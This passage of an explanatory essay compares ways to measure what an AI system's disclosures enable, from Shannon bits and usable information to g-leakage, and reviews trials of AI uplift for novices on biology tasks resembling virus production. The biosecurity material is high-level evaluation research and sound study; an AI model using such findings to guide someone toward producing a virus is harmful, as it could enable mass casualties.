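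Park, Herzele and Koeth reject this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They recalculated Bothe's results with modern data and found that his graphite was too impure to be practical. He had misjudged how many neutrons pure carbon absorbs, mainly because he used a wrong value for how carbon scatters them. The American physicists used the same wrong value. In the same month as Bothe, Enrico Fermi in New York also found less of the impurity than he expected and could not explain the difference.

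The missing fact did reach the German authorities. Another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months, and the army acknowledged it in a February 1942 review. The army still rejected graphite because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce. American physicists had found a supplier in Pennsylvania with exceptionally pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite. Germany had lost access to American coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for making steel.

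The American programme also shows how knowing that something is feasible can help people who have the means to act on it. In May 1942 a test with the new graphite came within half a percent of the neutron multiplication needed for a chain reaction, which showed that slightly purer graphite would be enough. The government soon gave graphite the highest priority in war production, and the first reactor ran that December.

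The army review is strong evidence for Park and colleagues' view, since the people who decided against graphite knew about the boron. It is not conclusive, because by 1942 the army wanted only projects that would produce results soon, and it might have reacted differently if Bothe had recognised the problem a year earlier. A manager at the German manufacturer also claimed in 1947 that it could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. But that would not have been enough for a reactor, and good coke would still have been scarce.

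The historians could all agree that the fact contained about 1 bit and still disagree about its importance. They have to study coke imports, steel production and the army's priorities to settle that disagreement.

### Answers that carry no bits

Some answers save an enormous amount of work without conveying any information in Shannon's sense. For example, 8,051 is the product of the primes 83 and 97, which anyone can find with some patience. Since 8,051 has no other pair of prime factors, the number determines the answer. Someone who could calculate instantly would assign that pair a probability of 1 on seeing the number, so telling them the factors would give them log₂(1/1) = 0 bits.

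Finding the factors of 8,051 takes minutes, but RSA, a common form of encryption, relies on nobody being able to factor a published number hundreds of digits long in a useful time. Anyone who learns the factors can read the messages that the number protects. By Shannon's measure they have learned nothing, because the public number already determines its factors.

An evaluator who measured a real recipient's beliefs would get a different result, because real people do not know the factors of long numbers and would give any particular pair a tiny probability before the disclosure. But these beliefs break the usual rules of probability, under which anything that follows with certainty from what you know has a probability of 1. Proofs about leakage that rely on these rules do not apply directly. An evaluator has to choose between an ideal recipient, for whom the factors are worth zero bits, and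 a more realistic one, whose beliefs require a different theory.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide such a theory. They begin with a set of prediction methods, V, which contains everything that a particular recipient is able to do. The V-entropy of an unknown Y is the lowest average surprisal that any method in V can achieve when predicting Y. The usable information in a message X is the amount by which seeing X lowers it:

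usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y given X)

If V contains every possible method, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, the result can differ greatly. Suppose an army intercepts an encrypted message that states whether an attack will come at dawn or at dusk, and considers both equally likely. An analyst who cannot decrypt the message can predict the time no better than chance. The V-entropy is 1 bit with or without the message, so the usable information is zero. Once someone decrypts the message, the analyst can predict the time with certainty, and the usable information is 1 bit. Shannon's measure gives 1 bit in both cases, because a reader with unlimited computing power could have decrypted the original message.

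In Shannon's theory, the data processing inequality states that no calculation performed on a message can increase the information it contains about something else. Calculation can increase usable information, however, and Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since people and machines find decrypted text more useful than encrypted text. Usable information can also depend on direction. Multiplying two primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so a recipient who can get the product from the primes may be unable to get the primes from the product.

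Two later papers describe versions of usable information that suit measuring disclosures. Usable information is an average over many possible messages, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for a single message, whose value is negative if the recipient would have predicted better by ignoring the message. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) includes a conditional version, which measures how much a message adds to what the recipient already has. For someone who already has the public number, its factors add zero bits by Shannon's measure but can add a great deal of usable information.

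A cryptographic key is a similar case. A typical key has 256 bits, and the disk it unlocks might hold a terabyte, about 31 billion times as much. Suppose a thief steals the encrypted disk and knows how the encryption works. At most 256 bits of uncertainty about the disk's contents remain, because the disk and the key together determine everything on it. If only one key produces readable files, no uncertainty remains, since a thief with unlimited computing power could find that key by trying them all. By Shannon's measure, the thief therefore already has almost all the information on the disk. In practice, the thief can't read the files until someone hands over the key.

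Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove a related result for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random key into a long sequence that looks random. A million binary digits produced from a 256-bit key have a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. But for an observer with realistic limits on computing time and no key, their entropy is close to a million bits. Learning the key gives that observer far more than 256 bits' worth of predictions.

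Finzi and colleagues define entropy for a limited observer by finding the program that describes the data most compactly while running within a time limit, counting both the program's length and the surprisal that remains when it predicts the data. The remaining surprisal is the "time-bounded entropy", the part that looks random to this observer. The program's length is the "epiplexity", the part that the observer can learn as a pattern and perhaps reuse elsewhere.

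One example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training method are short, but the trained system contains megabytes of learned skill. By the usual measures of information, someone who already has the rules and the method would gain almost nothing from a copy of the trained system, but the copy would save them thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips.

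An experiment in the paper measures how the work grows as more bits are hidden. The researchers took a row of 32 cells, each either 0 or 1, and changed it four times according to a simple rule. They then trained a language model to predict the result with some of the original cells hidden. The computing needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model were working through every combination of them. At that rate, each extra hidden bit doubles the work, so revealing 10 bits cuts the work by a factor of about a thousand, the same as for the vault. Depending on how long the full task takes, that could save a fraction of a second or a decade.

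The location of the PHP flaw can also be a zero-bit answer. Someone who picks lines at random from a million needs 20 bits to find it, but PHP's source code is public, and a reader with unlimited time could work out both the flaw and the attack from it. The same holds for the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". If the algorithms are public, a full description of an attack on them would give zero bits to an ideal mathematician.

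An AI system that has never had access to a secret cannot leak it in the sense that noninterference rules out, but it may still work out something dangerous from public material. Even a limit of zero bits would not prevent this if the limit assumed an ideal recipient.

Usable information corrects this fault, but it requires an evaluator to decide what goes into V. The right choice is different for a teenager with a laptop than for an intelligence agency with a data centre. The choice also goes out of date. When an AI system that can find flaws in code becomes available, everyone who can use it has a larger V, and the usable information in an old disclosure changes even though its wording stays the same.

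Usable information is still measured in bits. Decrypting the intercepted message would have produced exactly 1 bit of it even if the message had given the time of the officers' lunch instead of the time of the attack.

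## How a large disclosure can enable no harm

The combination of the ten-dial vault contains only 100 bits. An AI system could give a burglar millions of times as much information without making the vault any less safe. This happens if the burglar could easily have found the information elsewhere, or if it is irrelevant, wrong or unreadable. It also happens if the burglar still lacks something that no message can replace, such as a metal key or manual skill.

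### Redundant, irrelevant and unreadable disclosures

Suppose the vault's manufacturer publishes a 500-page manual online, and the burglar asks an AI system for the contents instead of downloading it. The manual has about a million characters. English carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the context, so the answer conveys about a million bits to someone who has never seen the manual. But the answer saves the burglar only the minute a download would have taken. The evaluators need to know that the manual is online to discover this, because the answer and the burglar's beliefs don't show it.

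Whether someone could find the same information elsewhere also depends on their tools. Some developers of AI tools for biology publish only part of how a tool works, sometimes to limit misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can rebuild such tools from limited public information. If an agent can, leaking the withheld details adds little for anyone who has that agent, although the same leak might have enabled much harm before such agents existed.

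Irrelevant information can look as secret as dangerous information. If an AI system reveals the combinations of a million vaults that banks have scrapped, it discloses 100 million bits but enables no theft, because the combinations no longer open anything. An automatic filter would probably still flag every combination, and the score that Glukhov and colleagues propose would count all of them in full unless the evaluators knew that the vaults were gone.

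Encrypted data is the most extreme case. A thief who steals an encrypted disk holding 8 trillion bits has almost all the information on it by Shannon's measure, but can't read any of it without the key. If the owner had instead used a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the data and never reused, the thief would gain no information about the disk's contents. If the files were unpredictable to begin with, the two disclosures differ by almost 8 trillion bits, yet the thief can't read the files in either case.

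Encryption may only postpone the harm from the first disk, since the thief can keep the disk until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

### Nine right settings and a wrong one

An informant reads out all ten of the vault's settings but gets one wrong, without knowing which. A burglar who trusts the informant will try the combination and fail. Even if the burglar knows that exactly one setting is wrong, 10,230 combinations remain, because any of the ten dials could be the wrong one and each has 1,023 other settings. The burglar has then gained almost 87 of the 100 bits, but at one attempt a week the search still takes 98 years on average.

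AI systems make errors of this kind. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI assistance with laboratory work at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Early in the study's development, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound. It repeatedly told people to press a red button on laboratory equipment that had no red button, which caused a lot of confusion. The researchers had fewer of these problems with OpenAI's o1 model, which they used in the study. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day biology exercise, five with only the internet and five who also had o1. Three of the five with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it, but these numbers are far too small to support a conclusion.

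### When something else is missing

Now suppose the vault also needs a metal key, which only the bank's manager carries. The burglar's chance of opening it is

chance of having the combination × chance of having the key

If the second number is zero, the product is zero, and learning all 100 bits of the combination doesn't change it.

In biology, the missing component may be skill. Experienced laboratory workers can tell by looking whether cells are healthy and can handle them without contaminating them. They learn this tacit knowledge mostly by practice and find it hard to put into words. Someone without it might fail even with perfect written instructions.

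By early 2025, AI models had plenty of written knowledge. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It was much less clear whether a novice could use that knowledge in the laboratory.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest test of this question so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They spent four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without any AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus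 the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests and replies, were off, so their refusals can't explain the results.

Participants worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The organisers told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find their own instructions and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

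| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

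Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

The result surprised most people who made a forecast. In a companion survey, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. The organisers had planned for an even bigger gap, and the low completion rates left the trial too small to detect a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with these numbers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

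Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated an 86% probability that AI helps at least a little.

Several other results also suggest that AI helped these novices somewhat. The AI group finished cell culture about six days earlier on average. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed each one, except for the final step of assembling DNA. But AI rarely got the novices to the end of the tasks, which someone trying to cause harm would usually have to reach.

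### Whether more text meant more success

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 requests a day, or roughly 850 each over the eight-week trial. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (roughly a million words) per person, which allows a rough test of whether larger disclosures help more. If the size of a disclosure were a good guide to how much it helps, the heavy users should have succeeded much more often.

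Hong and colleagues checked this only for cell culture, because too few people completed the later tasks. Participants who used more tokens per session on average, by one standard deviation (a typical difference between participants), had 39% higher odds of succeeding. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The 95% interval for the odds ratio of 1.39 runs from 0.71 to 2.73, which includes 1, or no relationship, so the result is not statistically significant. The number of images that participants uploaded for the models to look at did not predict success either.

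About 69% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture. Starting from that rate, one standard deviation more tokens would go with a success rate of 75% on the best estimate, but the data are compatible with anything from 61% to 86%. Hong and colleagues interpret this result as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, in which a larger dose produces a larger effect. Their interpretation would support the claim that the amount of information disclosed doesn't track what it enables, but the range is too wide to settle the matter, because a rise from 69% to 86% would be a strong dose-response relationship.

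The participants also chose how much to use the models. If those who were struggling asked the most questions, their difficulties could have hidden a real benefit from using them.

Token counts are also a poor measure of bits. Someone who asks the same question five times receives about five times as much text but hardly any more information, and a correct page contains about as many tokens as a wrong one. A better test would count only the new, true and task-relevant information each person learned, but nobody measured this.

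Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning did predict success at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.91 (1.24 to 2.94) across both groups. The two intervals overlap too much to conclude that the reader's ability matters more than the amount of reading.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

Lack of skill was the obvious explanation for the low completion rates, and some evidence supports it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps. Between weeks two and eight, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet users became more convinced that it would have helped.

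But the models also gave wrong answers, especially about DNA. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than internet users but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, analyzes the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. It focuses on a step that requires no manual skill. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and decide how to join them.

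Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task, which made it look as though 44 people knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used wrong pieces, and another four used an unsuitable method. Of the 29 people left with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

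Participants had to make two products, each of which required one particular pair from a set of 17 pieces. There are 136 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes about 7 bits, or only about 14 bits for both products. After eight weeks and hundreds of requests, 27 people still did not have this information.

Skill mattered too, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Those who chose correctly may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case their 41% success rate overstates what the others could have done with better advice. If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at this generous rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. Wrong advice could therefore account for a large part of the missing uplift on this task.

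### Fourfold gains on a computer

Models of the same generation helped novices far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices, from backgrounds such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it.

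Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with AI did better than experts without it. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of them. The participants knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the test questions online, but these problems seem too small to explain a fourfold difference.

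The bottom of this interval, 2.63, is just above the top of Active Site's pooled interval, 2.62. The two studies don't contradict each other, because one measured accuracy and the other measured completed laboratory tasks, but the gap between their results still needs an explanation.

Part of the explanation is that laboratory work succeeds only if every step does. A novice might have a 20% chance of working out a correct plan and, given a correct plan, a 5% chance of carrying it out, which makes the overall chance of success 1%. If AI raises the chance of a correct plan by 60 percentage points, to 80%, the overall chance rises by only three points, to 4%. In groups the size of Active Site's, this would mean about three successes instead of one, a difference that could easily be luck. If the novice has no chance of carrying out the plan, the overall chance stays at zero.

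This arithmetic explains why a large improvement in knowledge might be hard to see in a trial, but it doesn't fully reconcile the two studies. Quadrupling one chance also quadruples the product, and Active Site's pooled estimate makes a fourfold effect unlikely. So AI probably improved the participants' plans by much less than it improved the test answers. The internet group had eight weeks to find good instructions, and many evidently did. Since 55% of the group succeeded at cell culture, even perfect help could not have raised that rate more than 1.8-fold. In DNA assembly, where the internet group had much more room for improvement, the models' advice was often wrong.

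Active Site also explains the low completion rate as the product of the chances of completing each task. If success at each task were independent, the rates in the table would predict about one finisher in the internet group and one or two in the AI group. In fact, five people finished in the internet group and four in the AI group. The same people tended to succeed at several tasks, partly because only those who had succeeded at cell culture could move on to producing a virus. Perhaps the finishers were skilled enough to finish with or without AI, while AI mostly helped weaker participants get further before they failed. The results for the 22 steps fit this explanation, but nine finishers are too few to test it.

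### People who already have the skill

The same improvement in planning helps a skilled person far more. For someone with a 90% chance of carrying out a correct plan, raising the chance of having one from 20% to 80% increases the overall chance of success from 18% to 72%. The skilled person gains 54 percentage points and the novice gains three, from what could be the same text. Like the bank employee who already knew nine settings, the skilled person has most of what the task requires.

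A trial with novices therefore can't show that a disclosure is harmless in everyone's hands. A co-author of Active Site's trial, writing for METR, points out that the trial covers only one kind of threat and calls for studies of how much AI helps experts, which are harder to run. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) are more worried than the trial's results would suggest, arguing that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

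Even for novices, the trial could underestimate or overestimate how much AI helps. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models might have spotted problems in photographs of their experiments, so people with more practice at using AI might have done better. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. A novice working alone would also face those obstacles, and advice that helped in the trial might then achieve nothing.

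### Newer models and the missing step

The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly worded requests much better. The researchers think a new trial could find greater uplift, but no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published yet.

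Most of the more recent tests involve no novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of how well AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Such tests can show whether a model can identify the next step, but not whether a beginner could carry it out. Working scientists use AI a great deal but still seem to find it less useful in the laboratory than elsewhere, according to a 2026 study that Hall reports on in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

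If newer models correctly identify the pieces of DNA that older models got wrong, uplift could rise without longer answers. Automation could also raise uplift without any new disclosure. A machine that carries out written instructions would supply the skill many participants lacked, so instructions that had been useless to a novice could become dangerous.

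## Weighting a disclosure by what it is worth to the recipient

A count of bits leaves out what the recipient can do with the information. An obvious fix is to weight the disclosure by it, and statisticians, decision analysts and computer security researchers have each found a way to do this. The security researchers started from the fact that a count of bits can be a poor guide even to how easily an attacker can guess a secret.

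### Two programs and a 64-bit secret

*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) compares two programs that each read a secret number and print something about it. Suppose the secret is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, so it contains 64 bits. The "all-or-nothing" program prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise prints 1. The "nine-digit" program always prints the last nine binary digits of the secret.

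The nine-digit program leaks 9 bits and leaves 55 unknown. An attacker who has seen its output still has 2⁵⁵ candidates to choose from, so the chance of guessing the secret in one try is 2⁻⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion.

The output of the all-or-nothing program depends only on the secret, so the leak equals the output's average surprisal. Seven times in eight the program prints 1, which carries log₂(8/7), or 0.193 bits. One time in eight it prints the secret, which carries 64 bits. The average is

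7/8 × 0.193 + 1/8 × 64 = 8.17 bits

The all-or-nothing program leaks fewer bits, but one time in eight it reveals the entire secret. The attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try is therefore just above 1/8, about 4.5 quadrillion times the chance with the nine-digit program.

Measuring the average number of guesses an attacker would need doesn't help either. It makes the all-or-nothing program look almost 400 times safer, because the seven in eight cases where guessing is hopeless dominate the average.

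Smith proposed measuring the danger directly, by the probability that the attacker's best single guess is right, which he called vulnerability. Before either program runs, the vulnerability is 2⁻⁶⁴. The all-or-nothing program multiplies it by 2⁶¹ and the nine-digit program by 2⁹. The base-2 logarithm of this factor is the min-entropy leakage, which is 61 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second.

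This measure ranks the two programs correctly, but it too can mislead, by giving the same score to two kinds of question when one is far more useful if repeated. Suppose a burglar can ask yes-or-no questions about a safe with 1,024 settings. "Is it 500?" and "Is it above 512?" both double the chance of then guessing the setting, from 1/1,024 to 2/1,024, so each leaks 1 bit of min-entropy. Yet ten questions about single settings raise the chance only to 11/1,024, or about 1%, while ten questions that each halve the remaining range find the setting for certain. Shannon's measure does better here, since it assigns about 0.011 bits to the first question and 1 bit to the second.

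Smith also described a program that prints all but the last three binary digits of the secret. This always leaves eight candidates, so the chance of guessing correctly in one try is 1/8, about the same as with the all-or-nothing program. Which program is worse depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker who gets three guesses has a 3/8 chance against this program, but still only about 1/8 against the all-or-nothing program.

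Now suppose the attacker gets one guess, and the penalty for a wrong guess equals the reward for a right one. With three digits missing, guessing has an expected loss, so the attacker should give up. With the all-or-nothing program, the attacker can wait to guess until the program prints the secret. In *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, Chatzikokolakis (2013) uses extra guesses and penalties in this way to show that the ranking can reverse. Smith had already conceded that it would be hard to cover such a range of threats with a single number.

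### Multiplying each outcome by its importance

The simplest way to bring in consequences is to give each outcome a weight, w, and insert it into the formula for entropy:

weighted entropy = Σ w × p × log₂(1/p)

Belis and Guiasu proposed this kind of weighting in 1968. According to *Basic inequalities for weighted entropies* (2015), its purpose was to distinguish outcomes that have the same probability and so contribute equally to Shannon's entropy. *Weighted entropy* (2017) calls Shannon's version "context-free" and treats that as both the reason for its success and a drawback. Statisticians still use weighted versions. For example, *On Weighted Entropy Generating Function* (2025) studies how long a system lasts before it fails and gives longer lifetimes more weight.

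Glukhov and colleagues propose a score that already uses weights of this kind, but only 1 and 0. With those weights, the average fall in weighted entropy equals their expected leakage, provided the recipient's beliefs match how the system chooses its replies. Weighted entropy therefore looks like the natural way to extend their score to any number of weights.

To see how it performs, suppose exactly one of three safes is unlocked, and a burglar has time to try only one. The table shows what the burglar would get from each choice.

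| Burglar's choice | Office safe unlocked (probability 1/2) | Shop safe unlocked (probability 1/4) | Jeweller's safe unlocked (probability 1/4) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try the office safe | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Try the shop safe | $0 | $20,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Try the jeweller's safe | $0 | $0 | $60,000 | $15,000 |

An informant then tells the burglar which safe is unlocked. The entropy was 1.5 bits and is now zero, so the tip conveys 1.5 bits. If the weights are the contents of the safes in thousands of dollars, the weighted entropy before the tip was

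10 × 1/2 × 1 + 20 × 1/4 × 2 + 60 × 1/4 × 2 = 45

and it too falls to zero. The unit is an odd one, thousands of dollars multiplied by bits. *Disutility as a Probability*, a note in *Management Science*, shows that weighted measures also have an interpretation in ordinary information theory, if we read the weights as probabilities. Dividing these weights by 60, for instance, gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1. If those were the chances that damage follows from each outcome, the weighted entropy would be 0.75 bits, which is the average surprisal counted only on the occasions when damage follows.

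If the jeweller's safe held $600,000 instead of $60,000, the weighted entropy would be 315, so the same tip would count for seven times as much. This seems right only if we ignore what the burglar would have done without the tip.

### What the tip changes

Howard's value of information, which the first section introduced, compares two decisions:

value of information = best expected payoff with the information − best expected payoff without it

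Without the tip, the burglar tries the jeweller's safe and expects $15,000. With it, the burglar always tries the unlocked safe and expects

1/2 × $10,000 + 1/4 × $20,000 + 1/4 × $60,000 = $25,000

The tip is therefore worth $10,000. It would still be worth $10,000 if the jewels were worth $600,000, because the burglar could expect to take $150,000 without the tip and $160,000 with it. The burglar would try the jeweller's safe anyway, and would find it open one time in four with or without the tip. The tip helps only on the other nights, when it sends the burglar to the office or the shop. If the owners lose exactly what the burglar takes, the enabled harm is also $10,000, and none of it falls on the jeweller.

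A tip can even be worth nothing and still have a high weighted score. Suppose the jewels are worth $600,000, and the informant can say only whether the office safe is the unlocked one, and is right 90% of the time. The tip conveys 0.53 bits. If the informant points to the office, the burglar gives the office safe a 90% chance of being unlocked and each of the others 5%. Trying the office safe then brings in $9,000 on average, and trying the jeweller's brings in $30,000. The burglar goes to the jeweller's whatever the informant says, so the tip is worth nothing. The weighted entropy still falls by 85, nearly twice as much as it did with a perfect tip and jewels worth $60,000.

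Weighted entropy assigns an importance weight to each possible fact. Whatever positive weights are chosen, it counts any tip that makes the recipient less uncertain about an important fact as a leak, even if the tip changes no one's decision. Whether a tip changes a decision depends on the recipient's options, which the formula leaves out.

Howard's main example, which Howard and Matheson reprint, shows that the value of information can differ greatly from its size in bits. A company is bidding for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million (Howard gave no currency), and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from zero to $2 million. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, which brings an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost would raise that profit by about $10,000. Learning the rival bid instead would raise it by about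 $281,000, 27 times as much, because the company could then bid just below its rival whenever that was worth doing.

The company's cost contains about 10 bits and the rival bid about 11 when both are measured to the nearest thousand dollars, but their values to the recipient differ by a factor of 27.

The cost and the rival bid are independent, so their bits add, for a total of about 21. But knowing both facts is worth about $302,000, roughly $10,000 more than their separate values combined. A developer who valued each disclosure separately and added the results would underestimate what a recipient gains from having both.

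These values are averages, and a particular disclosure can be worth more or less. In a second paper in the same collection, Howard calculated that learning its own cost would make no difference to the company 59% of the time and leave it worse off 22% of the time, for instance because it bids higher and loses the contract.

The method does limit how much a disclosure can be worth. Howard observed that nobody should pay more for a study than for a perfect answer to the same question. Likewise, no hint about which safe is unlocked can be worth more than $10,000 to this burglar, however long and detailed it is.

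### Gain functions and g-leakage

Security researchers arrived at much the same calculation from Smith's problem. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) replaces the single guess with a list of actions and a gain function, g, which gives the benefit of each action for each value of the secret. The table of safes is a gain function, and so is a table with 1 for guessing the secret exactly and 0 for anything else. With that second table, the calculation reduces to Smith's vulnerability. Other tables can reward a guess that is close to the secret, right about part of it, or right within three tries.

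The calculation begins with the prior vulnerability, which is the best expected gain before the disclosure. For each action, multiply the gain for each value of the secret by the prior probability of that value, add up the results, and then take the action with the highest total:

prior vulnerability = max over actions of Σ prior × gain

After the disclosure, the recipient has new probabilities and may choose a different action. For each possible output, repeat the calculation with the posterior in place of the prior. The posterior vulnerability is the average of these results, weighted by how likely each output is:

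posterior vulnerability = Σ P(output) × (max over actions of Σ posterior × gain)

For the burglar, the prior vulnerability is $15,000 and the posterior vulnerability is $25,000. The original version of g-leakage is multiplicative and takes the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior, here log₂(25/15), or 0.74 bits. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, later developed an additive version, which takes the difference. When the gains are in dollars, additive leakage is the same quantity as Howard's value of information.

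| Measure of the informant's perfect tip | Jewels worth $60,000 | Jewels worth $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Fall in weighted entropy | 45 | 315 |
| Multiplicative g-leakage | 0.74 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Additive g-leakage (value of information) | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Raising the value of the jewels leaves two of the measures unchanged, raises one sevenfold, and lowers another by seven-eighths. Only the last row gives the increase in expected theft.

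Multiplicative leakage falls because the same $10,000 is a smaller fraction of what the burglar expected anyway. It also doesn't reflect the overall stakes. If all three safes held a thousand times as much, the ratio would still be 25 to 15, but the difference would grow from $10,000 to $10 million, so someone who wants to limit damage needs to measure the difference.

Alvim and colleagues illustrate the choice with a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program reveals the password of one user, chosen at random. For an attacker who wants the whole database, the chance of guessing it rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. For an attacker who will settle for anybody's password, the chance rises from 1/1,024 to certainty. The multiplicative leakage is 10 bits in both cases, but the additive leakage is negligible in the first and 0.999 in the second. For a third attacker, who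 wants one particular user's password, the chance rises from about 0.1% to 0.2%, a leak of 1.016 bits according to Chatzikokolakis. All three attackers see the same output, but only the second gains much from it.

If the recipient's success would cost $1 million, raising its probability from 0.000001 to 0.300001 adds $300,000 to the expected loss, and so does raising it from 0.4 to 0.7. Alvim and colleagues remark that the first rise seems far more significant, which may well be true for someone trying to detect that a system has a leak.

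A gain function can also account for the importance of a rare outcome, which a measure based only on correct guesses ignores. In another example from the same paper, one person in 125 has a certain cancer. A test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 7% of healthy people. Even after a positive result, the chance of cancer is only about 9%, so the guess most likely to be correct is always "no cancer", and the test leaks nothing by Smith's measure. But suppose correctly identifying a cancer patient is worth 124 times as much as correctly identifying a healthy person. The best guess now depends on the result, and the same test multiplies the expected gain by 1.83.

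Later researchers have widened the family further. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022), for example, applies a gain function to the probability of guessing correctly, which gives a class of measures that includes several earlier ones.

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) proved in *An axiomatization of information flow measures* that any measure of how exposed a secret is equals the best expected gain under some gain function, provided it meets two conditions. The measure must change continuously with the attacker's probabilities, and it must be convex, which here means that observing a system never lowers the secret's exposure on average. Anyone who uses such a measure has therefore implicitly adopted a table of payoffs.

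### The payoff behind Shannon's bits

Shannon's measure also corresponds to a gain function, that of the forecaster mentioned earlier, whose penalty is surprisal. The forecaster's gain is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true answer. Their best strategy is to state what they really believe, and their expected gain is then the negative of the entropy. A disclosure raises this expected gain by exactly the mutual information, so Shannon leakage is additive g-leakage under the logarithmic gain function.

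Alvim and colleagues point out that this gain function is unusual in two ways. The forecaster has infinitely many possible actions, since they can state any set of probabilities. Losses have no limit, because a forecaster who gives the truth a probability of zero suffers an infinite loss.

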